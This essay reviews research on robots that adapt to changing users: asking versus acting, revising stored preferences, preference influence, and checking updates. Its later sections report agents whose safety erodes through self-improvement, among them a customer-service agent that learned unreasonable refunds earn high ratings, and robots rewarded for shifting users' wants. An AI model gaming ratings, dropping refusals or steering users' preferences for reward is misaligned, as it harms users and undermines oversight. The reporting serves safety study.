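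Two checks with real people gave similar results. In the first, six participants recorded their intentions for five days, and a language model turned these into simulated tasks. The robot scored 0.498 in the single-home setting. In the second, six people chose the resident's activities by typing, and the robot scored 0.488. These checks make the simulated routines more credible, but nobody received help from a physical robot or was affected by its mistakes.

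### Deciding when to ask

Feedback in the evening comes too late to fix a mistake at lunch, so the robot may do better to ask before it acts. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same simulated household but lets the robot ask questions. At each hourly step, the robot can ask about the resident's general intention and then about the particular task, until it reaches its daily limit on questions.

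In the main version, reinforcement learning trains the robot to decide between asking and acting. Let c be the price of a question. The rewards for each decision are:

- 1 for acting without a question when the robot's choice is right;
- −1 for acting without a question when the choice is wrong;
- 1 − c for asking when the robot needed to;
- −c for asking when it did not.

These rewards imply a threshold. If the robot has a probability p of being right, acting at once earns 2p − 1 on average, while asking earns 1 − p − c. For a single decision, asking is better only when

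p < (2 − c)/3

With c = 0.2, the limit is 60%. After one contrary lunch, at 78%, a robot trained this way would feed the woman or leave her to feed herself without asking. After two, at 43%, it would ask. Even if questions carried no penalty, it would ask only below 67%, because an unnecessary question earns no reward. Training over a whole day may shift the limit, since an answer can also be useful later.

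Another version has the robot ask when the chance of a mistake exceeds the burden of a question divided by the harm of a mistake. If a question takes five seconds of the woman's time and a mistake takes a minute, the robot should ask whenever it is less than about 92% sure, so it would ask at 78%. The right threshold depends heavily on what a mistake would do. Putting a mug in the wrong place is much less serious than offering hot soup to someone who has just started talking.

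To judge a whole series of decisions, He and colleagues propose a measure they call clarification utility:

U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.60. One that asks at one step in four and is right 80% of the time scores 0.80/1.25 = 0.64. A third that asks at six steps in ten and is right 90% of the time scores 0.90/1.6 = 0.56, so the most accurate robot ranks last. That ranking may suit someone who finds talking tiring, but it would be a poor way to choose a robot that handles medicines, because the measure penalizes every question equally and ignores how serious the mistakes are.

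In tests with ten simulated residents, versions that could ask questions were generally more accurate than those that could not. The version that asked most was accurate but inefficient. The two trained versions described above were highly accurate with fewer questions, and they tended to ask more at first and less once they had gathered some history.

This pattern works when the resident's traits stay the same, as they did in these tests, but it could fail if the resident's preferences change after the robot has stopped asking. Asking also worked unusually well here because the resident's answer always replaced the robot's guess with the true intention or task. A real person may give a vague answer or not yet know what they want.

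### Revising what the robot remembers

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a user's preference changes after the robot has stored it. The system, PAHF, keeps short written notes about each user. When a request is unclear, PAHF looks for relevant notes. If it finds none, it can ask one question and save the answer before acting. If the user corrects the result, a language model decides whether the correction contains a preference worth keeping. If so, PAHF compares the preference with the most similar note and either rewrites that note or adds a new one.

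The tests used 40 simulated users, each making 30 requests per phase. For each request, the system had to choose the right object or the right place to put one. In the first phase, it learned the users' preferences from questions and corrections, and in the second it applied its notes without any feedback. The users' preferences were then reversed. For example, a user who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink, and one who had stored things on high shelves for hygiene now wanted them low, within easy reach. The system then went through another learning phase and another test.

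| What the system could use | Success before the change | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Memory and questions | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Memory and corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Memory, questions and corrections | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the change, the system that could only ask questions did worse than the one with no memory. It had a note for almost everything, so requests no longer seemed unclear and it stopped asking. Corrections solved this problem because users gave them whether or not the system was confident. Once corrections were available, adding questions made little difference to success after the change but reduced mistakes during learning.

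In a second test, on online shopping, the system with questions alone reached 56.0% after the change, compared with 27.0% without memory. So an outdated memory can be better than none. But in both tests, corrections did better than questions alone.

A robot needs corrections to adapt well when nothing in the requests or the scene reveals that a preference has changed. Suppose a preference changes once, at a random point in 100 requests. Even if the robot knew both preferences, its best strategy without feedback would be to follow the old one for the first 50 requests and the new one for the rest, making about 25 mistakes on average. If it received a clear correction after its first mistake, it would make only that one.

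This assumes that the user corrects every mistake. If she corrects half of them, the robot makes two mistakes on average before it learns of the change, and if she corrects one in five, it makes five. The method depends on the user's attention and effort, just as the sorting cell depends on the operator watching the arm.

A correction in words can also handle exceptions better than the calculation at the start of this section. In an example from Liang and colleagues, the robot knows that a user likes Coke and brings her one when she is sleepy, but she replies that she prefers tea at such times. The software can record this as a condition and leave the general preference unchanged. If the robot had only seen her refuse the Coke, it could not have distinguished a lasting change from a passing mood.

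But if a system rewrites a note after one correction, a confused user, or a visitor answering for her, could change a preference that took months to establish. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not explicitly handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback. Storing the old note with its date would at least make such an error easy to reverse.

### Choosing a policy for a different partner

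Revising one note at a time is slow when a different person takes over. An older approach is to prepare several policies, each for a different kind of partner, and choose among them during work. By 2021, researchers had developed two methods that together do this. A-POMDP is a decision model in which the robot estimates what it can't observe directly about its partner, such as tiredness or unwillingness to accept help. Adaptive Bayesian Policy Selection keeps a library of such policies and chooses the one that appears to suit the current partner.

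An invented example shows how the choice works. A factory robot has a fast policy for experienced operators and a slow one for novices. With an experienced operator, the fast policy is worth 10 points and the slow one 6. With a novice, the fast policy is worth 2 and the slow one 8. If b is the probability that the operator is experienced, the robot should use the fast policy when

10b + 2(1 − b) > 6b + 8(1 − b)

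which means when b is above 60%. If it starts at 50%, one observation that favours experience by 4 to 1 raises b to 80%, and the robot can switch immediately without any retraining. An engineer can also test every stored policy in advance.

However, the library may not contain a suitable description of the user. Suppose a new operator has an injured wrist and behaves in a way that would occur 2% of the time with a novice and 0.5% of the time with an expert. The software would calculate an 80% chance that the operator is a novice, although neither description fits. It should therefore also check whether the best match explains the behaviour well, and ask for help if it doesn't.

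COOPERA provides some newer evidence on changing partners, though its robot retrains instead of choosing from a library. Ma and colleagues had the robot help three simulated residents in turn, one a day, for nine days. In a single home, it scored 0.439 on the last day. When the software could not infer the residents' traits, the score fell to 0.239, a far larger loss than with one resident. The inferred traits seem to have been most useful for telling people apart. Experience with three residents helped only moderately with a fourth, raising the score from 0.258 to 0.343.

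### When the person adjusts too

In all these methods the robot adapts to the person, but people also adapt to robots, like the user who learned to open their mouth less while talking so that the robot wouldn't bring the fork. In mutual adaptation, the robot estimates both what a person prefers and how willing they are to do things differently. One way to represent that willingness is as the probability α that the person will switch to the robot's way of working if the robot persists.

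An operator might pass parts to a robot arm from the left, although the arm could save two seconds per part if they came from the right. The robot could move to the right and wait there, but the confusion would waste 20 seconds. If half of all operators are flexible, with a probability of switching of α = 0.8, and half are set in their ways, with α = 0.1, the chance that this operator will switch is 45%. With N parts still to come, the average saving is 0.45 × 2N seconds, so the attempt is worthwhile if more than about 22 parts are left.

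If the operator keeps passing parts from the left, the probability that this person is flexible falls from 50% to 18%. The chance that the operator would switch at a second attempt falls to 23%, and the robot would need at least 44 more parts to justify trying again. A robot that did not learn from the first refusal would keep interrupting the operator.

A person's willingness to adapt can change as quickly as any preference. The woman with the muscle disease might take her cup from the other side in the morning but be unable to by mid-afternoon, and a robot could mistake that inability for stubbornness. People who give way to the robot may also be unhappy about it, so the robot may be wrong to treat their new habit as a preference.

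Influencing someone's next step is also different from trying to change their goal. Ghose and colleagues criticise earlier methods that try to change goals for assuming that people are unsure and open to influence, an assumption that fails with someone who knows what they want. Their own robot affects only which steps are left for the cook. Neither that robot nor the three systems tested in simulated homes and shops estimate how willing a person is to adjust. The simulated people also have no reason to adjust, because a recipe or profile determines what they want whatever the robot does.

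### Carrying out a preference the robot knows

An accurate user model is useful only if the policy can act on it. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by adding personal preferences to the simulated LIBERO tasks, giving a benchmark of 312 tasks and 37 preferences. Some preferences concern movement, such as keeping away from the stove, and some concern technique, such as picking up a mug by its handle. Others affect which object the robot should use. For example, someone who wants to protect the table needs the mug put on a coaster.

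The robot receives the preference in writing, so it doesn't have to infer it. The benchmark scores each attempt on completing the task and on satisfying the preference. The preference score can be zero, a quarter, three quarters or full marks, and it is zero if the task fails.

The best of six general-purpose models completed 97.6% of tasks when there was no preference. With a preference about movement, it completed 97.5%, but its preference score was 24.38%. With a preference about technique, it completed every task and had a preference score of 25.00%. Both preference scores are exactly what it would get if every completed task earned a quarter of full marks, so the model probably ignored the preferences and did the tasks in its usual way. When the preference changed which object the robot should use, it completed 19.12% of tasks. The paper gives an overall preference score of 37.92%, but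 this is higher than the score in any of the three categories, so it can't be their average.

A version of the same model that learned from demonstrations of the preferences did much better, completing about 85% of tasks with a preference score of about 82%. When the researchers rearranged the scene, these figures fell to 37% and 28%. A robot that had learned to keep a cup away from a laptop might therefore fail after someone moved the furniture, even though its user model was still correct. Training on ordinary tasks first and preferences afterwards also caused forgetting. The model then succeeded on 52% of tasks without a preference, compared with 91% when the researchers mixed the two kinds of training.

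Contradictory preferences are a particular problem for a robot with a memory, because a new note may not replace the old one. In one test by Li and colleagues, the instructions contained two preferences that could not both be satisfied. Although the score counted whichever one the robot satisfied better, it reached only 47.75%. A robot with two conflicting notes may therefore carry out neither properly. The benchmark uses fixed preferences, so it does not test whether a robot can replace an old preference with a new one.

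### What the methods cost the person

The systems differ in how much they require from the person and when.

| System | What the person has to do | Who the people were |
|---|---|---|
| Ghose and colleagues | Answer no questions, but say each step aloud so that the software can identify it | Simulated cooks, and one researcher in a single physical demonstration |
| Ma and colleagues | Give feedback at the end of each day | Simulated residents, routines recorded by six real people, and choices typed by six |
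| He and colleagues | Answer up to two questions an hour, within a daily limit, and give feedback afterwards | Ten simulated residents |
| Liang and colleagues | Answer at most one question per unclear request and correct mistakes | 40 simulated users |

Their success rates come from different tasks, so we can't use them to tell which system gives the most benefit for the least effort. Even the best results would leave a user with plenty to do. The full memory system succeeded 68.8% of the time after the change, so at that rate someone who made 30 requests a day would get about nine wrong results. She would have to notice each one, explain what was wrong and perhaps wait while the robot fixed it.

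Silent observation also requires cameras or microphones to track what the person does, and the robot may need several contrary examples before it responds. Someone who speaks easily but has weak hands could find it much less trouble to answer a short question than to deal with an unwanted cup on her tray. Someone with a speech impairment might find the question more trouble than the cup. None of these experiments measured how such users would weigh the two.

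The strongest results for adapting to a change in the user come from simulated people. They show that the software can recover when the change is clear and the feedback is correct, but not that real users would keep giving corrections for months or that the robot would save them more effort than it required. The few tests with real people also leave these questions open, because the six participants who recorded their routines never received the help, and the researcher in the cooking demonstration knew what the robot was designed to detect.

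Adaptation to gradual change is also largely untested. The simulated cooks switched recipes at a single step, and the users of the memory system had their preferences reversed between two phases. But as the woman's disease progressed, she would feed herself on most days in spring, on half of them by autumn and on few by the following year. A robot that could choose only between "feeds herself" and "wants to be fed" would spend much of that autumn switching between them. It would help her more if it learned what the days when she feeds herself have in common, such as an early lunch or a rested hand.

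## Which changes in a person the robot should follow

Even a robot that tracked a person's preferences perfectly could serve them badly, because its own behaviour can change what they want. Suppose a man is recovering from a hip operation and his robot fetches whatever he asks for. At first he gets up anyway, because he wants to walk normally again. After some weeks of being served, walking to the kitchen feels like a chore and he would rather not do it. The robot correctly records this new preference and fetches even more.

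Training can reinforce the problem. If developers reward a robot for how satisfied its user is later, the robot can score well either by serving his existing preferences better or by shifting them towards something easier to satisfy. Fetching a glass, for example, is much easier than getting a reluctant man to walk. This shift can happen without any intent to manipulate him, because training favours whatever behaviour scores higher.

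### Preferences as part of the state

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set this problem out formally. In a Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning, actions change the state of the world and one fixed reward function scores the results. Carroll and colleagues add a second variable, θ, for everything that affects how the person judges events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a can change both the world s and the person:

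T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Each θ has its own reward function, so the same action can score differently depending on the person's θ at the time. To compare policies, the designer has to decide which reward functions count. A policy counts as influencing the person if their preferences develop differently than they would have if the robot had done nothing.

A small example with invented scores uses the man with the new hip. Each week the robot fetches everything for him, walks with him to get things, or stays in its dock.

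| His preference | Robot fetches | Robot walks with him | Robot stays in its dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to walk | −6 | 2 | 0 |
| He would rather not walk | 4 | −2 | 0 |

The user prefers not to walk after a week in which the robot fetches things for him, and prefers to walk after any other week. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for choosing a policy. The next table shows the policy to choose under each standard over ten weeks, depending on his preference when the robot arrives.

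| Standard | How it scores the weeks | He wants to walk at first | He would rather not walk at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | By what he wants that week | Fetch | Fetch |
| Final preferences | By what he wants at the end | Fetch | Fetch |
| Initial preferences | By what he wanted at the start | Walk with him | Fetch |
| Natural shifts | By what he would have wanted that week without the robot | Walk with him | Fetch for a week, then walk with him |
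| Current preferences without influence | By what he wants that week, but the robot may not alter how his preferences develop | Walk with him | Stay in the dock for a week, then walk with him |
| Short-sighted | By what he wants now, ignoring later weeks | Walk with him | Fetch |
| Privileged preferences | By preferences that someone has chosen as correct, here wanting to walk | Walk with him | Walk with him |
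| Unanimous | Every preference he could come to have must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Stay in the dock | Stay in the dock |

Under the current-preferences standard, fetching loses 6 points in the first week and then earns 4 in each of the other nine, for a total of 30. Walking with him earns only 20, so the robot scores higher by changing him, although he objects at the start. This incentive to influence him appears once the robot plans at least six weeks ahead. A shorter horizon removes it but can lead the robot to overlook later harm, as when a recommender system gets clicks with headlines that later make users distrust it.

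The final-preferences standard leaves even more room for influence because his early objections don't count. Judged by his final preferences, fetching would earn 4 points and walking only 2, even over a single week. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles this standard, since people rate a reply after it has affected them.

Following the man's initial preferences protects him only if he starts out wanting to walk. If his daughter waited on him for a month before the robot arrived, the robot would preserve his habit of being waited on. Retraining the robot every few months might not help, because he would still say he wants things fetched. Following initial preferences can also cause people to lose them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life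 if he had it. An assistant that follows his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even after he came to hate it.

Under the natural-shifts standard, the robot cannot aim to improve on what would have happened without it. If pain and boredom would have made the man stop walking without a robot, the robot must judge its help by the wishes he would have had after giving up. The version that forbids influence is stricter and would rule out encouragement that could have kept him walking. A short-sighted robot can get stuck after one bad week. If it fetches everything while he has flu, he will prefer fetching the following week, and the robot will keep doing it.

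With privileged preferences, the robot does what most people would probably want here, but only because someone decided in advance that walking is good for him. If his hip becomes chronically painful and walking no longer helps, the robot will keep urging him to get out of his chair.

Carroll and colleagues propose the unanimous standard. Among the policies that pass, they choose one that cannot be improved for one set of preferences without making another worse off. In the example, only inaction passes. The man who wants to walk needs at least three weeks of walking to outweigh each week of fetching, while the man who would rather not walk will accept at most two. If the reluctant man disliked walking half as much, at −1 a week, he would accept four, and eight weeks of walking with two of fetching would pass. Whether the robot helps at all therefore depends on a difference in dislike that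 nobody could measure reliably.

The scores also don't determine which standard is right. Suppose the −6 and the 4 belonged to physiotherapy exercises that he hates at first and later values. The arithmetic would be the same, but most people would now side with his final preferences. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definition of the best policy that works in every case, though people manage to help one another acceptably without one. Their analysis also assumes that the designer knows the person's preferences and how they change, and can define inaction. Defining inaction is hard because, without the robot, the man might have had a carer, a helpful daughter or nobody.

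### Limiting influence or using it

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the unanimous standard would often recommend doing nothing. They think influence on preferences is unavoidable and sometimes desirable, so they want to limit it, not eliminate it. Their evidence that software already has such influence includes an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing the posts people saw shifted the emotions they expressed.

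They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. One of their proposed limits caps the conflict between these layers:

Σ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε

Here sₜ is the person's situation, including their beliefs, D measures how strongly the layers disagree about what to do, γ can give later conflict less weight, and ε is the most conflict the designer will tolerate. Suppose the man's short-term wants favour fetching with a probability of 0.9, while his idea of himself as an active person favours it with a probability of 0.1. Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the suggested measures, puts the disagreement at 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot could reduce the disagreement by helping him walk, but it would also fall to zero if he stopped thinking of himself as active.

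A second limit requires the person, looking back with their final preferences, to endorse the whole course of events. This shares the weakness of the final-preferences standard, because after months of fetching he may approve of everything. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, which would have to provide most of the protection in this example. The paper is theoretical and leaves the designer to choose how much conflict or regret to allow. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the criticism to society, since a system that adapts to a user's current preferences can also miss changes in social values.

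Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, argue that a robot should influence people deliberately. Their proposed robot estimates hidden states such as trust and comfort, and its reward has one part for the task and another for the person's satisfaction. It might slow down, for example, to rebuild the trust of someone it has startled. They admit that a robot able to influence people for the better can also manipulate them, but argue that influence left out of the model is harder to control. Their suggested safeguards include a cap on how fast the robot may change someone's trust and a training term that protects autonomy, but they have built neither.

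Their preliminary study shows that a robot's movements affect what people think of it. Students were told to drive a four-legged Spot robot in a way they considered either competent or incompetent. Observers didn't know which instruction the driver had received, but their ratings correlated with it at 0.69. This result falls well short of showing that a robot can change what people want, and it doesn't address whether a robot should. In the hip example, the reward for satisfaction would favour fetching unless the safeguards worked.

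All of these proposals need a way to tell a real change of mind from an inconsistent answer. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey, not involving robots, that tested how stable people's answers are. In three to five sessions over up to two weeks, 404 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. On average, they changed their answer to the same case about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case was hard.

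Some people relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They might have been tired, or they might have worked out what mattered to them, and no one could tell which from their choices alone. Similarly, a robot that sees the man stop walking to the kitchen cannot tell why from his behaviour alone. It also needs to know his reasons, although people can be wrong about their own reasons.

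### Disputes in homes and workplaces

The case for convenience depends on what people do with the effort they save. The woman with the muscle disease may have enough strength to fetch her own drinks or to spend an evening with friends, but not both, so a robot that fetches the drinks lets her see her friends. For the man with the new hip, walking to get a drink is part of the treatment. *Responsible Personalisation* distinguishes help that makes a person more able to act from help that replaces their judgement or action. It also warns that a robot's measures of success can conceal dependence, because a man who asks for more help looks like an engaged user. If the robot breaks down or goes back to the supplier, someone who relies on it may suddenly be unable to cope.

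A robot that records how the woman's hand moves might notice her decline and adjust its help before she has to report the change herself, since reporting it may be tiring or upsetting. But the same records can reveal her moods, her routines and the progress of her illness, and agreeing to a camera doesn't mean she has agreed to let the robot infer these things. The robot's actions can also give information away. If it reminds her aloud to take a particular medicine, her visitors learn about her condition without seeing any data. *Responsible Personalisation* adds that people often disclose information freely despite saying that they care about privacy, so the fact that she hasn't objected is poor evidence that she doesn't mind.

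A user who repeats a workaround may not want it to be permanent. *SPEAR*, a position paper on software agents (Long and Chilton, 2026), describes a user who lets an agent book travel with her personal card because the company account is unavailable. The agent later proposes the same card, she accepts because it is easy, and a one-off exception becomes routine. Similarly, the woman at home might let the robot enter her bedroom without asking while she has flu. Treating ten such visits as standing permission would spare her a question every morning, which matters if speaking tires her. But she gave the permission because she was ill, and accepting a default is weaker evidence of what she wants than choosing it. The robot should store the reason with the permission and ask again once she is well.

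Stored history can also distort how a system treats a refusal. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes an invented conversation in which a tired user repeatedly refuses to write a report. The chatbot has a record that the user fears losing their job, so it treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to write the report. The paper proposes a possible mechanism for language models but reports no experiment. The danger would be greater with a robot, because "no" may mean that it should take its gripper off someone's arm. A refusal of physical contact should stop the movement, whatever the robot's model of the user predicts.

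Disagreements between a user and a carer rarely have a technical answer. The man's daughter may want the robot to refuse to fetch things for him until he has walked. She remembers what he wanted before the operation, and she will have to look after him if he doesn't recover. He can reply that it is his body and his home, and that how he handles a bad day is not her concern. *Responsible Personalisation* recommends that users, experts and ethicists agree in advance on cases where needs may override preferences. It also warns that people will feel controlled if a robot keeps overriding them. The daughter could reasonably set reminders that he can dismiss, but letting her make the robot withhold a glass of water would give her far more power over him.

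At work, the employer usually owns the robot and can discipline the person beside it. Suppose the sorting cell could estimate the operator's fatigue. The employer has good reason to want this, because the arm could slow down before a tired operator made a dangerous mistake. But the operator could reasonably object if a manager can use the same estimate to decide who keeps a job. The cell could use the estimate to adjust its speed and then delete it, which would protect the operator without leaving a record for managers.

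When several people share a robot, a shared user model tends to follow whoever uses it most. If a husband makes 40 corrections a week and his wife makes five, he supplies about 89% of the evidence. Separate models would be fairer to her, but the robot would have to identify who is speaking or moving, which means watching everyone more closely. It would also have to keep each person's model private from the other.

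Consent is hardest to handle when a person's capacity varies. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later orders it to get her some. If she had developed dementia in between, her earlier request might be the better guide, since she made it when she could weigh the consequences. But the later Alice has to live by that request, and she may no longer share the concerns behind it. Capacity can also vary with the decision and the time of day. Someone might be able to choose lunch but not to decide whether to accept a new camera. A robot could seek agreement to lasting changes when the person is most alert, with a trusted person present. It should still respect a refusal of touch at any hour, because stopping when someone pulls away requires much less certainty about their capacity than acting on a yes.

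### Letting people inspect, renew and erase the user model

*Responsible Personalisation* recommends that people be able to see and delete their data, ask why the robot behaved as it did, and pause, change or reset its behaviour. It also says robots should disclose what they infer as well as what they record. The man's robot could list "prefers not to walk to the kitchen", with the date and the observations behind it, and he could then reply that he was only sore that week. Long and Chilton similarly propose that users of software agents be able to edit stored preferences, permissions and histories.

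An editable model helps only if people look at it, so Long and Chilton also suggest asking people whether to keep a preference. If the robot stored 30 preferences and checked each one every three months, it would ask about ten questions a month. But asking again is still vulnerable to the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe, because a man who has got used to the robot fetching his drinks will probably confirm that he likes it. The wording may also affect his answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people judged the same medical treatment more favourably when they heard how many patients survive than when they heard how many die. "Shall I keep fetching your drinks?" may get a different answer from "Would you like to start getting your own drinks again?" It would be better for the robot to ask after a few days of walking together, and to remind him what he wanted before the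 operation.

The robot can also test an old assumption by occasionally offering something different. *Responsible Personalisation* recommends this, but warns that unpredictability can distress some people, including some autistic children, so the changes should be gradual and announced.

Limits on what a robot may infer protect privacy but also prevent some useful help. A robot that may not estimate fatigue can't slow down for a tired user. The limits are easier to set for a robot with one job. A feeding robot needs to detect when the user's mouth is open but doesn't need to infer whether the user is depressed. A household companion's role has no such clear boundary, so it is harder to say which inferences go too far. *Responsible Personalisation* therefore favours controls that people can adjust for each situation over a single choice between full personalisation and none.

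A right to reset would let people erase a user model that has become wrong or intrusive. However, a full reset also deletes useful knowledge, such as how the woman likes her cup held, and the robot may fall back on stereotypes about people of her age or diagnosis. Resetting one topic at a time would avoid much of this. A reset also can't undo the robot's past effects on a person. Erasing the man's user model, for example, would not make his leg stronger. The case for erasing everything is much clearer when the robot moves to another household, because it would otherwise apply assumptions about one person to the care of another.

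These safeguards are mostly proposals. *Responsible Personalisation* describes a robot that gives memory exercises to older adults with mild cognitive impairment. They can override its suggestions, and therapists check the user model for outdated assumptions, but this is a worked example, not a trial. *SPEAR* reports no test either. Liang and colleagues used simulated users to show that corrections can repair an outdated memory, but those users never had to find the error in a list or decide whether it was worth fixing. A basic trial could plant a few false preferences in people's user models, with their prior consent, and count how many they found and corrected within a month. It should include people with weak hands or failing memory.

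## Checking an updated system before it returns to work

After a robot relearns a task or revises its user model, somebody has to decide whether the new version may work beside people. The existing test results are for the old version. Some may still hold, but an update can raise average performance while removing a rare behaviour that keeps someone safe.

Suppose the home robot must stop whenever the woman with the muscle disease pulls away, which happens in 5 of every 1,000 attempts to help her. The old policy stops every time she does this and succeeds in 90% of the other attempts. An update raises that 90% to 95%, but the robot now stops only three of those five times. Its overall success rate still rises from about 90% to about 95%, because the two missed stops lower it by only 0.2 percentage points.

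*F4R* (2026), which retrains robots on their own failures, reports a lower-stakes case. After one round of retraining, success at putting fruit in a basket rose from 65% to 100%, but success at placing a cup on a coaster fell from 60% to 50%. Average success over the two tasks still rose, from 62.5% to 75%. A second round, using the new failures, raised success on the cup task to 90%. The earlier fall could be chance, since the success rates for the separate tasks are all multiples of five, which is consistent with as few as 20 attempts per task. The repair also required letting the robot fail, which is tolerable when it is placing a cup but not when it needs to stop.

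A change intended as a precaution can also break something. In *Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026), researchers replayed a saved program for a coffee-mug task on revised robot code. The robot completed the task only when they bypassed a stopping check in that code. The runs with and without the check had the same first 51 commands and results. A higher score on selected tests had not revealed the problem. The system's instructions therefore call for three sets of tests after each revision: the failures it should fix, related cases, and earlier successes that it might affect.

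Updates can also disable protections that nobody has changed. The failure detector in *SAFE*, for example, reads values inside the policy. Retraining the policy may change what those values mean, so the old alarm limit might no longer fit. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends testing the updated policy together with its monitor, safety filter and fallback, under the changed conditions.

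### Misevolution in software agents

The evidence that self-improvement can erode safety comes mainly from software. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, introduced the term misevolution for self-improvement that leads to unintended harmful behaviour. They studied programs built on language models that changed by retraining the model, storing experience in memory, creating or adopting tools, or reorganising the steps that produce an answer.

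One coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary programming problems and stored summaries of the strategies it used. In a separate experiment, software spent 20 rounds improving a workflow for coding tasks. The table shows how both systems then handled requests for harmful code, and how much of the lost safety a simple added instruction restored.

| | Before | After self-improvement | After the added instruction |
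|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

One new workflow that looked harmless generated three answers and combined them, but it tended to favour the most detailed answer, which could be the most harmful one if the request was harmful. In tests of tool-making with eight language models, agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average.

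Safety declined gradually when models retrained themselves, but a simulated customer-service agent stayed stable and then collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned from this to associate refunds with good ratings. A monthly inspection could miss such a change for weeks, so it makes sense to test a robot's memory after significant additions as well as on a schedule.

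Simulated household tasks provide more relevant evidence for robots than tests of refusing to write harmful code, which has little to do with moving an arm safely. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents gathered experience from harmless household tasks only and then received harmful instructions. All seven models carried out more of these instructions than they had before gathering the experience. GPT-4o's rate rose from 21.2% to 29.0%, and Claude-4.5-Sonnet's from 30.1% to 39.0%. When the agents kept adding experience during use, the rate rose early and never returned to its starting level.

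Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the harm to the content of the stored experience, which records how to finish tasks but rarely when to hold back. Longer prompts were not the main cause. In a control test that replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o's rate was 23.4%, compared with 27.9% with experience gathered during use. Adding examples of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless tasks.

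This explanation could apply to any robot that learns mostly from completed work. A feeding robot that stores its successful meals will have thousands of examples of bringing the fork closer and very few of correctly leaving it where it was. The effect may differ in size for collaborative robots, because the simulated agents were following harmful instructions, whereas a collaborative robot is more likely to hurt someone while doing its normal job.

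Robots also have a problem that software agents don't, drift in the body, which Nguyen and colleagues add as a fifth path to misevolution. If a technician fits a heavier gripper and nobody updates the robot's model of its arm, every simulated test will show the arm stopping sooner than it does.

### Five layers of checks on an update

In their September 2026 survey, Nguyen and colleagues arrange the possible safeguards in five layers: a limit on the size of an update, a test in simulation, a ban on losing protected safety skills, a check that the update matches what people want, and a way for people to pause or undo changes. Less demanding checks come before more demanding ones, so an update that changes too much never reaches the simulator.

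The size limit, or trust region, keeps each change small enough for people to notice and reverse any harm. It can shrink when the robot is uncertain. After a technician replaces the gripper, for instance, the limit might permit only slight changes to grasping until the robot has used the new gripper for a while. Researchers have tested related ideas on physical humanoids. One robot learned to climb stairs with a safety constraint built into its training. Another combined a simple physics-based footstep planner with learned control and crossed a 20-centimetre-wide beam 20 times without failing. But these methods restrict how a robot moves or explores, and can't be used to determine whether to accept an update to a robot already at work. Even a small update can also change what a robot does. In the sorting cell, a shift of 0.02 in one probability can be enough to send an object to a different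 box.

Simulation is the most developed layer, at least for comparing policies. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight robot policies in a learned world model, which predicts what a camera would see after each action. The comparison took 100 hours of processing on a graphics card, and its scores correlated with real-world results at 0.989. This correlation shows that the model can rank policies by success, but a rare hazard would hardly affect the ranking.

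*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) searched for hazards by adding dangerous details to images of a scene. Given the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot moved its gripper towards the block and touched a person's hand. When the researchers recreated the scenes with real props, they observed the predicted unsafe behaviours. This is good evidence that a world model can reveal hazards, but it doesn't show how many the model misses. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such tests become less reliable as the physical robot changes and no longer matches the model.

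The ban on losing protected skills is the least mature layer. Nguyen and colleagues propose it themselves and know of no humanoid system that enforces it. The safety-regression rate described earlier would count violations but not prevent them. A similar rule already exists for ordinary task skills in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026), where software plans a task and calls on a learned policy to carry out parts of it. A new policy must satisfy

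r_new(s) ≥ r_old(s) − δ

for every skill s that the system checks. Here r is the success rate and δ the loss that the developers tolerate. The system checks skills separately because its fallbacks can finish a task after the new policy has failed, which would make that policy look better than it is.

Applying this rule to safety would require two changes. First, the system checks only skills that the new policy has used often enough, and stopping when someone pulls away may be too rare to qualify, so developers would have to stage such situations. Second, they would have to compare every update with the version that originally passed the safety tests. The rule compares each policy with the one currently in service, so if δ is one percentage point, ten successive updates could all pass and together lower performance on a skill by ten points.

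Nguyen and colleagues point to methods for training models from human feedback as a way to check an update against people's wishes. These methods show how a robot can learn preferences, but not how reliably a person could approve or reject an update. The check matters most when a robot generates its own training goals, because no human may have looked at them. The Eureka system writes its goals as program code, which an engineer can at least read. Asking the user is also limited, because each comparison between two versions gives at most one bit of information. Finding her favourite among eight versions therefore takes at least three comparisons.

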